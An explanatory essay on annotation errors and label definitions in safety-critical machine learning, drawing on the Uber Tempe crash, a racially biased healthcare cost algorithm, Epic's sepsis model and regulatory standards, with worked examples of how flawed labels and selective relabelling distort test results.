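Suppose annotators have drawn boxes around 60,000 of 100,000 pedestrians when the client decides that each box must include any bicycle the pedestrian is pushing. If one pedestrian in 200 is pushing a bicycle, 300 of the finished boxes are now wrong. The boxes are labelled only "pedestrian", so reviewers have to check all 60,000 to find those 300. If the annotators had recorded "pushing a bicycle" as an attribute from the start, reviewers could find them with a simple search.

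If the team carries on without relabelling, the dataset will contain 300 pushed bicycles labelled under the old rule and 200 under the new one. With a random split into training and test images, about 60% of these cases in the test set will follow the old rule. If the two kinds of box differ so much that a detector can match only one of them, a detector that always includes the bicycle will fail on about 60% of these test cases, and one that always leaves it out will fail on about 40%. The engineers would prefer the second detector, although the client changed the rule to prevent the bicycle from being left out.

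Agreement between annotators won't reveal the problem if they label the same image under the same version of the guidelines, so the team needs a record of which version each batch followed. A head of research told Saeeda and colleagues that his team couldn't trace which annotation version had caused which issue. Their paper describes version-controlled guidelines as current industry practice but also lists missing version control as a cause of inconsistency, so practice presumably varies between firms.

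### Eighteen types of annotation error

For their taxonomy, Saeeda and colleagues identified 64 codes, or recurring topics, in the transcripts, removed those with three mentions or fewer, and arrived at 18 types of error. They use "annotation error" for anything in the labelling process that harms the data, not only for a label that breaks the guideline. They divide the types into completeness (whether everything necessary is there), accuracy (whether the labels match reality) and consistency (whether different people or tools would label the same item in the same way). The rows below add a second division, by where the fault lies:

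| Where the fault lies | Completeness | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips by annotators | Missing attributes | Wrong class; badly drawn boxes; errors caused by bias | Disagreement between annotators |
| Faults in the instructions | Missing edge cases | Insufficient guidance; wrong level of detail | Ambiguous instructions |
| Faults in the process | No feedback loop; privacy and compliance gaps; unbalanced selection of data; unsynchronised or uncalibrated sensors | None | Annotators don't know the purpose; poor hand-offs; too little review and logging; no common standards; labels that don't align between sensors |

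Some error types could go in more than one row. Errors caused by bias, for example, include annotators approving a tool's suggestions without checking them, which a better process might prevent. Even so, only five of the 18 types are mainly slips by annotators, and half are faults in the process. Participants most often mentioned insufficient guidance as an accuracy problem and ambiguous instructions as a consistency problem. Only three of them work for an annotation firm, so these answers are not just suppliers blaming their clients. But an error that people mention often is not necessarily common or dangerous, and the rule about mentions would remove a rare fault even if it could be fatal.

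Annotators cannot correct some process faults. If a camera and a laser scanner record a tenth of a second apart, an object moving at 50 km/h relative to the car will appear about 1.4 metres from its true position in one of them. A box that fits the object in the image will then miss it in the laser scan.

The list also mixes errors with their causes. One interviewee mentioned confusion over whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant. A wrong label for that person could count as a wrong class, a missing edge case, an ambiguous instruction and a lack of knowledge about the annotation's purpose. Engineers can use the taxonomy to look for causes, but they cannot add up its entries to get an error rate. Measuring an error rate requires the kind of audit described earlier.

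The taxonomy has no separate entry for guideline mismatches, although a safety case needs one. The closest entry is the wrong level of detail, for which one interviewee described using a US class list that did not include trams. Annotators could follow that list perfectly and still leave trams unlabelled in the data for a European car.

Four practitioners assessed the taxonomy through a questionnaire: a safety expert at a carmaker, a machine-learning engineer at a supplier, and two people at firms further down the supply chain. The safety expert compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that engineers use to analyse conventional parts. The others thought it could be used as a checklist and for training new staff. They also wanted fewer overlapping categories, a clearer distinction between errors by people and by tools, and a rating of how severe and likely each error is. Their answers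 show that the taxonomy makes sense to people in the industry, but nobody tested whether using it helps a team find more errors.

### What practitioners recommend

Most of the recommendations that Saeeda and colleagues collected concern the annotation guideline. Practitioners recommended testing it on a small batch, revising it where annotators struggle, and linking each batch to the version it followed. An expert at an annotation firm described tool developers, annotators and product owners meeting before they finalise the requirements. Others suggested starting from the data problems that could pose an unacceptable safety risk, having domain experts decide unclear cases, and perhaps paying bonuses for quality so that annotators don't rush difficult images. A participant in the first round recommended a running document of answers to annotators' questions, shared with everyone on the project.

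Some of this advice conflicts, because practitioners want simpler guidelines but also want every edge case documented. One objected to making annotators read 140 pages. Pictures and short explanations inside the labelling tool would help, because annotators could look up rare cases instead of memorising them, but somebody would still have to decide the rule for each case.

Telling annotators what the labels are for takes little effort and might reveal conflicts earlier. The evidence for this is a handful of remarks, but a firm could test it within a single project by telling half of its annotators how the car uses each box when it brakes, giving both halves the same images, and comparing how often each half reports a person pushing a bicycle as a problem.

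## Failures in systems already in use

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the system classified her and the path it predicted for her.

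### From class to predicted path in Tempe

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was generally to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, though the software could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it disregarded the object's earlier positions.

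| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
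| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Just after most of the times the software reclassified the woman, it had no earlier positions to use, so it treated her as stationary although she was walking. When it kept a class a little longer, it applied the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, although she was walking across it. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

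By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. It had ruled out hard braking when that could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

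By an illustrative calculation from NTSB's figures, the car could just have stopped in time if the software had correctly predicted, 2.5 seconds before impact, that she would keep walking across the road. The car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact and travelling at about 20 metres per second. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop.

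### A specification failure, not a proven labelling error

The software had no goal for pedestrians who cross between junctions, a clear specification insufficiency. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing there, and Uber had trained them to expect it. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

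It is less clear why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage of the final report, NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. Taken literally, that would mean the software's classification of a person depended partly on where they were. In the report's analysis, NTSB instead says that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, and that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Neither passage mentions labels, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical account of the system, does not discuss training data or annotation rules.

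Inconsistent labels for people pushing bicycles could have made the model switch between classes, but so could too few training examples, or too few laser scanner points from the woman at that distance. The software also repeatedly classified her as a vehicle, which no sensible annotation guideline would allow for a person with a bicycle. This suggests that confusion between "pedestrian" and "bicyclist" in the labels was at most part of the problem.

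Even so, the design made the system depend heavily on how it classified each object. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and added crossing between junctions as a possible goal for pedestrians. The first change matters more for labelling, because the car can now follow someone's movement even while their class is in doubt. Uber simulated the crash with the new software and reported that the system classified the woman correctly 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The new software included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much either of these two contributed.

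The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later had a motorised dummy push a bicycle across a closed track in front of a standard Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. An attentive operator or an active backup system would therefore probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe. The gap in the specification might then have attracted little attention outside the company.

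### Health cost as a label for health need

Nobody has shown that the labels in the Tempe case were wrong. The labels for a widely used American healthcare algorithm could all be accurate and still train it to predict the wrong thing. Hospitals and insurers use it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Its stated goal is to predict who will have complex health needs, but its developers trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost.

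Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical and insurance records. They reasoned that if the score measured health need equally well for both groups, Black and White patients with the same score should on average be equally ill. In symbols,

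E[*Y* | *R*, *W*] = E[*Y* | *R*, *B*],

where *Y* is a measure of the patient's health, *R* is the score, and *W* and *B* stand for White and Black patients. The main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions.

Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score. The hospital's system automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

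They attribute the gap to unequal access to care, which means that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In their data, Black patients cost $8,442 a year on average and had 1.90 active conditions, while White patients cost $7,540 and had 1.20. That is about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. The comparison is crude because some conditions cost far more to treat than others, but it shows how a group can be much sicker without costing much more.

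An auditor who compared every recorded cost with the insurance claims might have found no errors. Testing the model against those costs would not have revealed the bias either. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer explains that the algorithm predicted very accurately that Black patients would cost less. This is in effect a guideline mismatch, although the labels came from insurance claims, not annotators. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with a measure closer to the intended function.

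Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers considered cost a reasonable label up to a point, because sicker people tend to cost more and most health systems want to limit spending. Cost would be the right label if a hospital wanted to know only whose care would be expensive, but it was wrong here because the hospital used the score to decide who needed help.

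The researchers also changed the label. According to the trade publication HealthExec, retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. This is good evidence that the choice of label caused most of the problem. The 84% is a change in the scores, though, and does not show that any patient's health improved.

The new label is still a proxy. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes has one chronic condition fewer in the records, so counting conditions may underestimate illness in people with poor access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at blood tests and blood pressure, which helps because these can reveal untreated disease. Need is also not quite the right thing to select for, because hospitals want to enrol the patients who will benefit most and assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. If a patient is too ill for extra appointments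 to make a difference, a label that correctly records their need would be wrong as a measure of benefit.

### Several definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. No single test can diagnose it, so hospitals and researchers define it by combinations of signs, test results, treatments and billing codes. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that continuously scores patients' risk of sepsis so that staff can treat it early.

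In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported (0.5 is no better than chance).

Part of the disagreement was over what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. He says Epic's definition was based on billing codes alone and calls it imprecise. The Michigan team based its definition on the US government's criteria for hospital quality reporting, which combine signs such as fever with organ failure.

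A billing code records that a patient had sepsis during a hospital stay, but not when it began. A sepsis alert that comes after doctors have started treatment can therefore count as a success, even though it is useless as a warning.

Epic, quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, replied that hospitals could raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms. The choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds. Differences between hospitals' patients may explain some of it. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

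Other tests of the original model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The highest figure came from a study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, and the lowest from one that counted only predictions made before treatment began. The choice of definition could explain this spread, but so could differences between the hospitals where the studies took place.

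A better test is to keep the patients and the scores the same and change only the definition. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this for version 2 of the model, which Epic released in November 2022. Version 2 uses a different type of algorithm, and each hospital system trains it on its own patients. The team ran it on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing the scores to staff. The table gives the results, with alert thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms:

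| Definition | Main purpose | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged visits with sepsis | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Among the same patients, about two and a half times as many cases met the Sepsis-3 definition as met SEP-1. If a hospital required at least one in ten flagged visits to involve sepsis, the model would pass under Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on, and fail under the other two. If the hospital required an AUC of at least 0.9, the model would pass only under SEP-1. Dutta and colleagues summarise performance as highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of the share of alerts that were correct but not of the AUC. That share depends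 on how common sepsis is under each definition, so a broader definition gives the model an advantage on this measure.

None of the three definitions quite matches the purpose of an early warning. In this study, the Sepsis-3 clock starts when staff take a culture (a sample to test for bacteria) or give antibiotics, and the Adult Sepsis Event also relies on these actions. If nobody suspects an infection, a patient may die of sepsis without meeting either definition. An alert for that patient would be the most valuable the model could give, yet the test would count it as a false alarm. Reviewing the records of some flagged patients who received no treatment would show how often this happens.

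Dutta and colleagues also checked how well the model performed before staff had acted. Under Sepsis-3, its AUC did not fall when they used only predictions made before the first order for cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from signs that doctors had already noticed. The model's precision rose at the same time, so the restriction may also have changed the mix of patients.

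Epic changed the algorithm and the training method as well as the label between versions 1 and 2 of its sepsis model, so comparing the versions cannot show how much a better label helps. Dutta and colleagues cite a study of one emergency department in which version 1 had an AUC of 0.77 and version 2 had 0.90, both using the Sepsis-3 definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in four health systems, with many false alarms. Version 1 was still in wide use in May 2025, when Epic reported that 125 organisations were using it and 78 were using version 2.

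There is some evidence that the alerts save lives. In a before-and-after study that Dutta and colleagues describe, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. But that study identified sepsis by billing codes, so if the alerts led staff to notice and code milder cases, the death rate among coded patients would fall even if no one's chances of survival improved. The definition of sepsis can therefore distort the model's measured benefit as well as its measured accuracy.

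### How much a few cases can show

These cases prove that a wrong target or a missing case can get through development into systems people rely on, and they show how. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many comparable systems have similar faults. Outsiders could also find out an unusual amount about these cases. The NTSB had a death to investigate and recordings from Uber, Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, scores and outcomes, and the Michigan team had its own hospital's records.

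A clean record is weak evidence that a specification is complete. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit a bent post in one and a parked car in another, and a pedestrian damaged it in each of the other two. No test car had hit a pedestrian, so a safety engineer who read only those records would have had no reason to check how the software handled people crossing between junctions.

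Annotation guidelines rarely appear in public accounts of such failures, probably for several reasons. Obermeyer and colleagues note that companies usually keep large-scale algorithms and their training data secret, so researchers have to guess at causes from outside. Epic gives the full details of version 2's development only to its customers. In a crash, the car's recordings show which class the software chose but not which labels it learned from, and those labels may belong to a supplier. Investigators can also explain a crash well enough to recommend improvements without reading the guidelines, as the NTSB could recommend better supervision of operators without knowing how anyone had labelled a bicycle.

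To show that labelling was a cause in Tempe, investigators would have needed the labelling guideline in force when Uber trained the software, and every training example of a person pushing a bicycle. If annotators had labelled half of those people as pedestrians and the other half as bicyclists, the labels would be a likely cause of the switching between classes. If the labels were consistent but there were only a dozen examples, the fault would lie in how Uber collected its data. If there were thousands of consistent examples recorded at night, investigators would suspect the sensors or the model instead.

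## What standards and regulators require of labels

Investigators can compare an annotation guideline with the training labels only if the developer kept both. Some laws and standards call for such records, but they rarely state how accurate a label must be, and most of the detailed texts are voluntary. Even a standard that uses the word "shall" throughout may bind only the companies that claim to follow it or have agreed to it in a contract.

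### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to manage their training, validation and test data in ways that suit the system's intended purpose. The Act lists annotation and labelling among the operations this covers. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Under this rule, the provider of the American healthcare algorithm would have had to state that it used cost as a measure of health need, which a doctor might well have challenged.

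The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose". If "in view of the intended purpose" applies to errors as well as completeness, a label that leaves out a pushed bicycle is an error when the system needs to know about the bicycle, even if the annotator followed the guideline. On a narrower reading, the phrase applies only to "complete", and a provider could argue that any label matching the guideline is free of errors. The broader reading fits better with the duty to manage data according to the intended purpose. However, providers define that purpose themselves, in the instructions for use and the technical documentation, so under either reading the requirement could fail to cover a case they never thought of.

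Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of annotators. It applies directly to many medical devices, but not to cars, trains or aircraft. For these, the Act as adopted in 2024 only obliges the European Commission to take the requirements into account when it writes future rules under vehicle, rail and aviation law.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

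### Road vehicles

Carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Its introduction states that detailed requirements are not possible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The document instead focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

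Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists seven requirements from the specification that concern data. Developers have to:

- define a life cycle for their datasets
- design it so that they can revise the data when safety requirements change or problems appear in use
- include activities from gathering the data to maintaining them
- identify the properties of the data that matter for safety
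- analyse how the data could fall short, why, and whether that could violate a safety requirement
- write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate those shortcomings
- trace each dataset requirement to the safety requirements on the AI system

None of the seven mentions labels, but the last three connect labels to intended function, because a developer who follows them has to explain how a wrong label could make the car unsafe. The developer still chooses the tolerance, the checks and the acceptable number of errors.

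Hawkins applies the requirements to a component that recognises traffic signs, using the stop-sign example that Paterson and colleagues also describe. Both require each box to contain the whole sign. Unlike Gauerhof and colleagues, Hawkins sets no upper limit on the box's size, so a box around the entire image would comply.

His example also shows how easily a decision about data can change the specification. The component is for UK roads, but the images come from Germany. The team removes signs that do not apply in the UK, which leaves speed limits that look alike in both countries. A "50" sign means 50 km/h in Germany but 50 mph, or about 80 km/h, in the UK. The label "50" is safe if it records only the number on the sign, but not if the software treats it as a speed in km/h.

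The team also has too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so it merges them into one class to balance the dataset. The merge is harmless if the car responds to all these signs the same way. But it changes what the component can report, so whoever is responsible for the specification should approve it.

### The dataset life cycle in practice

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes the life cycle in more detail, from requirements through design, implementation (which includes labelling), verification and validation to maintenance. It lists nine properties that a dataset needs, including accuracy, correctness, completeness and traceability.

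Verification confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, while validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Checking bounding boxes against the labelling guideline is verification. Validation would test whether a car that relies on such boxes brakes in time for a person pushing a bicycle, so it can also reveal a mismatch between the guideline and the intended use.

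Abbaspour and colleagues work through much narrower examples. One requirement demands at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 have annotations, but a dataset of the same size would pass if every image had a wrong annotation. Another requirement accepts a pedestrian only if no more than 70% of the person is hidden, so a sample with 70.1% hidden fails. In a box of 40 by 100 pixels, that difference is four pixels, which is far too small for an annotator to estimate. Excluding these people is also questionable if the car has to brake for someone stepping out from behind a van.

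Abbaspour and colleagues' method for safety analysis is more useful for finding labelling problems. They recommend four established techniques, including the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design. For the box around a pedestrian, "no" can mean a missing label and "wrong" can mean the wrong class. "Less" can mean a box that leaves out part of what the car has to avoid, which could lead the team to consider a bicycle the pedestrian is pushing before anyone has labelled an image. Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge that HAZOP relies on expert judgement, so the results depend on who is on the team.

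ISO is starting work on a successor to ISO/PAS 8800. On 16 March 2026 it abandoned an earlier proposal for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October 2026 it registered a new project, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, whose second part will contain general requirements and is meant to become a full International Standard. That part will cover AI of any kind and leave machine learning to later parts, so detailed rules on labels, if ISO writes any, will probably appear in those later parts. DIN began a separate project, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, in June 2026.

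### Aviation and medicine

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to naming labels as something to be certified. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks applicants to write data quality requirements that cover relevance to the intended use, the annotation process and the accuracy of the data, and then to ensure that the labelled data are of high quality. The paper is non-binding guidance. EASA opened a consultation on more formal provisions for trustworthy AI in November 2025, but these are proposals and are not binding either.

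In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks medical device manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If the standard comes from clinicians' readings, they should also describe how they resolved disagreements. Manufacturers still have to choose the standard, such as a radiologist's report or a biopsy, and justify it for the device's intended use. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but the agency can ask for more evidence before it allows a device on the market.

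In England, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* adapts AMLAS, the York safety-case method, to healthcare. It says that manufacturers should define the intended use and its limits at the start, and that clinicians should judge whether the data are accurate enough to meet the safety requirements. It also warns against assuming that historical data from the hospital where the device will be used are unbiased. It does not say how many clinicians should label each case or what to do when they disagree.

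This supplement is voluntary, but the NHS also has two standards for managing clinical risk in health IT systems, DCB0129 and DCB0160. NHS Digital's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* states that compliance with both is mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A manufacturer that knows its labels are unreliable would therefore have good reason to treat this as a clinical risk, even without a rule on labelling.

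### Data standards for any industry

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in general. The part on processes, which BSI publishes in Britain as *Artificial intelligence data quality for analytics and machine learning*, includes guidance on how organisations should label training data for supervised learning. It applies to organisations of any type or size, so an online shop and a carmaker can use the same process. It can help a company organise its labelling, but the company needs another source to link its labelling to hazards.

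The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK-based professional network, published version 4.0 of its *Data Safety Guidance* in February 2026. The guidance lists 24 properties that data may need, and whether data have lost a property depends on their intended use. "Accuracy", for instance, means enough detail for the intended use, so a bounding box that is accurate enough for counting pedestrians may be too loose for braking.

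One of the guidance's six principles requires developers to preserve the intent of a data safety requirement when they break it down into more detailed ones. This comes close to a direct rule against guideline mismatches. A carmaker that requires labels for "the person and whatever they are pushing" would breach it if the instruction had become "the person" by the time it reached the annotators. Another principle extends the duties to every change and reuse of the data.

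To claim conformance, companies must provide evidence for each "shall" in the guidance, but no law requires them to make that claim. Where an industry standard sets its own objectives for data, that standard normally takes precedence.

### Handling a conflict over a pushed bicycle

Suppose a detector under test draws a box around a woman and the bicycle she is pushing. The label covers only the woman, so the two boxes have an IoU of 0.4 and the test records a failure. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a common way of handling such cases, called a data flywheel, in which software flags a suspected error, annotators relabel the item, and engineers retrain and redeploy the model. But if the guideline excludes bicycles, annotators who follow it will draw the same box again, so someone first has to find out what kind of conflict there is between the detector's box and the label.

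Reviewers should start with the intended function and work down to the label. Here the car must avoid both the woman and the bicycle, so they should check first whether the specification includes the bicycle, then whether the labelling guideline does, and only then whether the annotator followed the guideline.

| What the reviewers find | Kind of conflict | Who should decide on the change |
|---|---|---|
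| The specification omits pushed bicycles | Specification insufficiency | The engineer responsible for the safety of the whole system |
| The specification includes the bicycle but the guideline excludes it | Guideline mismatch | The owner of the guideline, with the owner of the specification |
| Both include the bicycle but the label does not | Annotation error | The head of the annotation team |
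| The image does not show whether she is pushing the bicycle or it is leaning on a wall behind her | Ambiguous case | The owner of the specification |

If the bicycle turns out to be leaning on the wall, the label may be right and the detector wrong, in which case nobody should change the label. The team that built the detector should provide information but not decide whether to change the label, because a change would improve its own results.

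If the reviewers find a guideline mismatch, the guideline's owner adds a sentence about pushed objects and gives the guideline a new version number. The team then has to search the training, internal test and verification data for other affected items, including those the detector passed. Software could look for bicycles close to pedestrians, and reviewers could check a random sample of the remaining pedestrians to estimate how many affected items the search missed. Prams, wheelchairs and shopping trolleys may need the same correction, as may laser scans labelled under the old guideline and any other product that uses the dataset.

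Annotators should relabel the affected items without seeing the detector's output, and the team should keep the old labels. The engineers can then score the old detector on both sets of test labels and the retrained detector on the new ones. This separates the effect of the new test labels from the effect of retraining.

The retest has to cover everything the component must recognise, because retraining on wider boxes could make the detector worse elsewhere, for instance by merging a pedestrian with a parked bicycle. The engineers also need some new verification images, since the old ones are no longer independent of the detector's development once they have studied those images to rewrite the guideline.

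The record of the change should contain the original image, label and detector output, the kind of conflict, the reason for the decision and the person who approved it. It should also list which items the team searched and changed, the guideline version for each, and the scores before and after. If the safety case cites a test result based on the old labels, someone has to update it.

### Correcting only the labels on which the model failed

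Reviewing test labels only where the detector failed biases the result in the detector's favour. Reviewers may be tempted to do this because there are few failures and each one might have been counted against the detector unfairly.

Suppose the test images show 1,000 people pushing bicycles. The labels correctly include the bicycle for 900 of them and leave it out for the other 100. The detector learned from similar labels, so it tends to make the same mistake. It leaves out the bicycle for 20 of the 900 correctly labelled people and for 80 of the other 100, so it is wrong about 100 people, or 10%.

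The test records only 40 failures. In 20 of them the detector is wrong, and in the other 20 the label is wrong. The engineers review all 40 and correct the 20 wrong labels, which turns those failures into passes. The recorded failure rate drops from 4% to 2%, even further from the true 10%. The engineers miss another 80 wrong labels that hide real failures, because the detector agreed with those labels and the test recorded passes.

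The partial correction also distorts comparisons between detectors. A second detector that always includes the bicycle has a true failure rate of zero, but the test now fails it on the 80 labels that are still wrong:

| Detector | Original labels | Only the first detector's failures corrected | All labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| Second detector, always right | 10% | 8% | 0% |

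The engineers would pick the first detector whether they used the original labels or the partly corrected ones. To avoid this, they have to recheck either every affected item or a random sample that includes passes as well as failures. If they can check only a sample, they should use it to estimate the true failure rate and leave the labels outside it unchanged until they can check all of them.

Correcting only the flagged labels in the training data is less harmful, because each correction still gives the detector a better example. But it does little to fix a recurring error the detector has already learned, because the labels that taught it the error match its output and so aren't flagged.

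### Required steps and good practice

The steps for the pushed bicycle combine the voluntary texts with ordinary engineering judgement. The middle column of the table names requirements that apply to a company claiming conformance, unless it says otherwise:

| Step | Basis in the texts | Good practice only |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the label to a safety requirement | ISO/PAS 8800 and SCSC require traceability | Giving annotators the safety requirement |
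| Classify the conflict | ISO/PAS 8800 requires an analysis of data shortcomings and their root causes | The four kinds of conflict |
| Decide who may change what | NHS Digital recommends that manufacturer and hospital agree who manages changes to the model | Separate owners for label, guideline and specification |
| Find other affected items | SCSC requires an assessment of every change that affects data safety | Searching the items that the model passed |
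| Relabel | ISO/PAS 8800 requires countermeasures against data shortcomings | Hiding the model's output from annotators |
| Retrain and retest | ISO/PAS 8800 requires verification against the safety requirements and has a section on retraining and revalidation | Scoring the old model on the new labels |
| Record the change | SCSC lists an audit trail among its data properties; the AI Act makes a description of labelling procedures binding for high-risk systems | Recording the reason for each changed label |

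Neither the data requirements that Hawkins lists nor SCSC's objectives specifically forbid correcting test labels only for the items a model failed. A company could follow both, document every correction and still report a failure rate of 2% for a detector that is wrong 10% of the time. An assessor can guard against this by asking how many of the items the model passed were also rechecked by reviewers.
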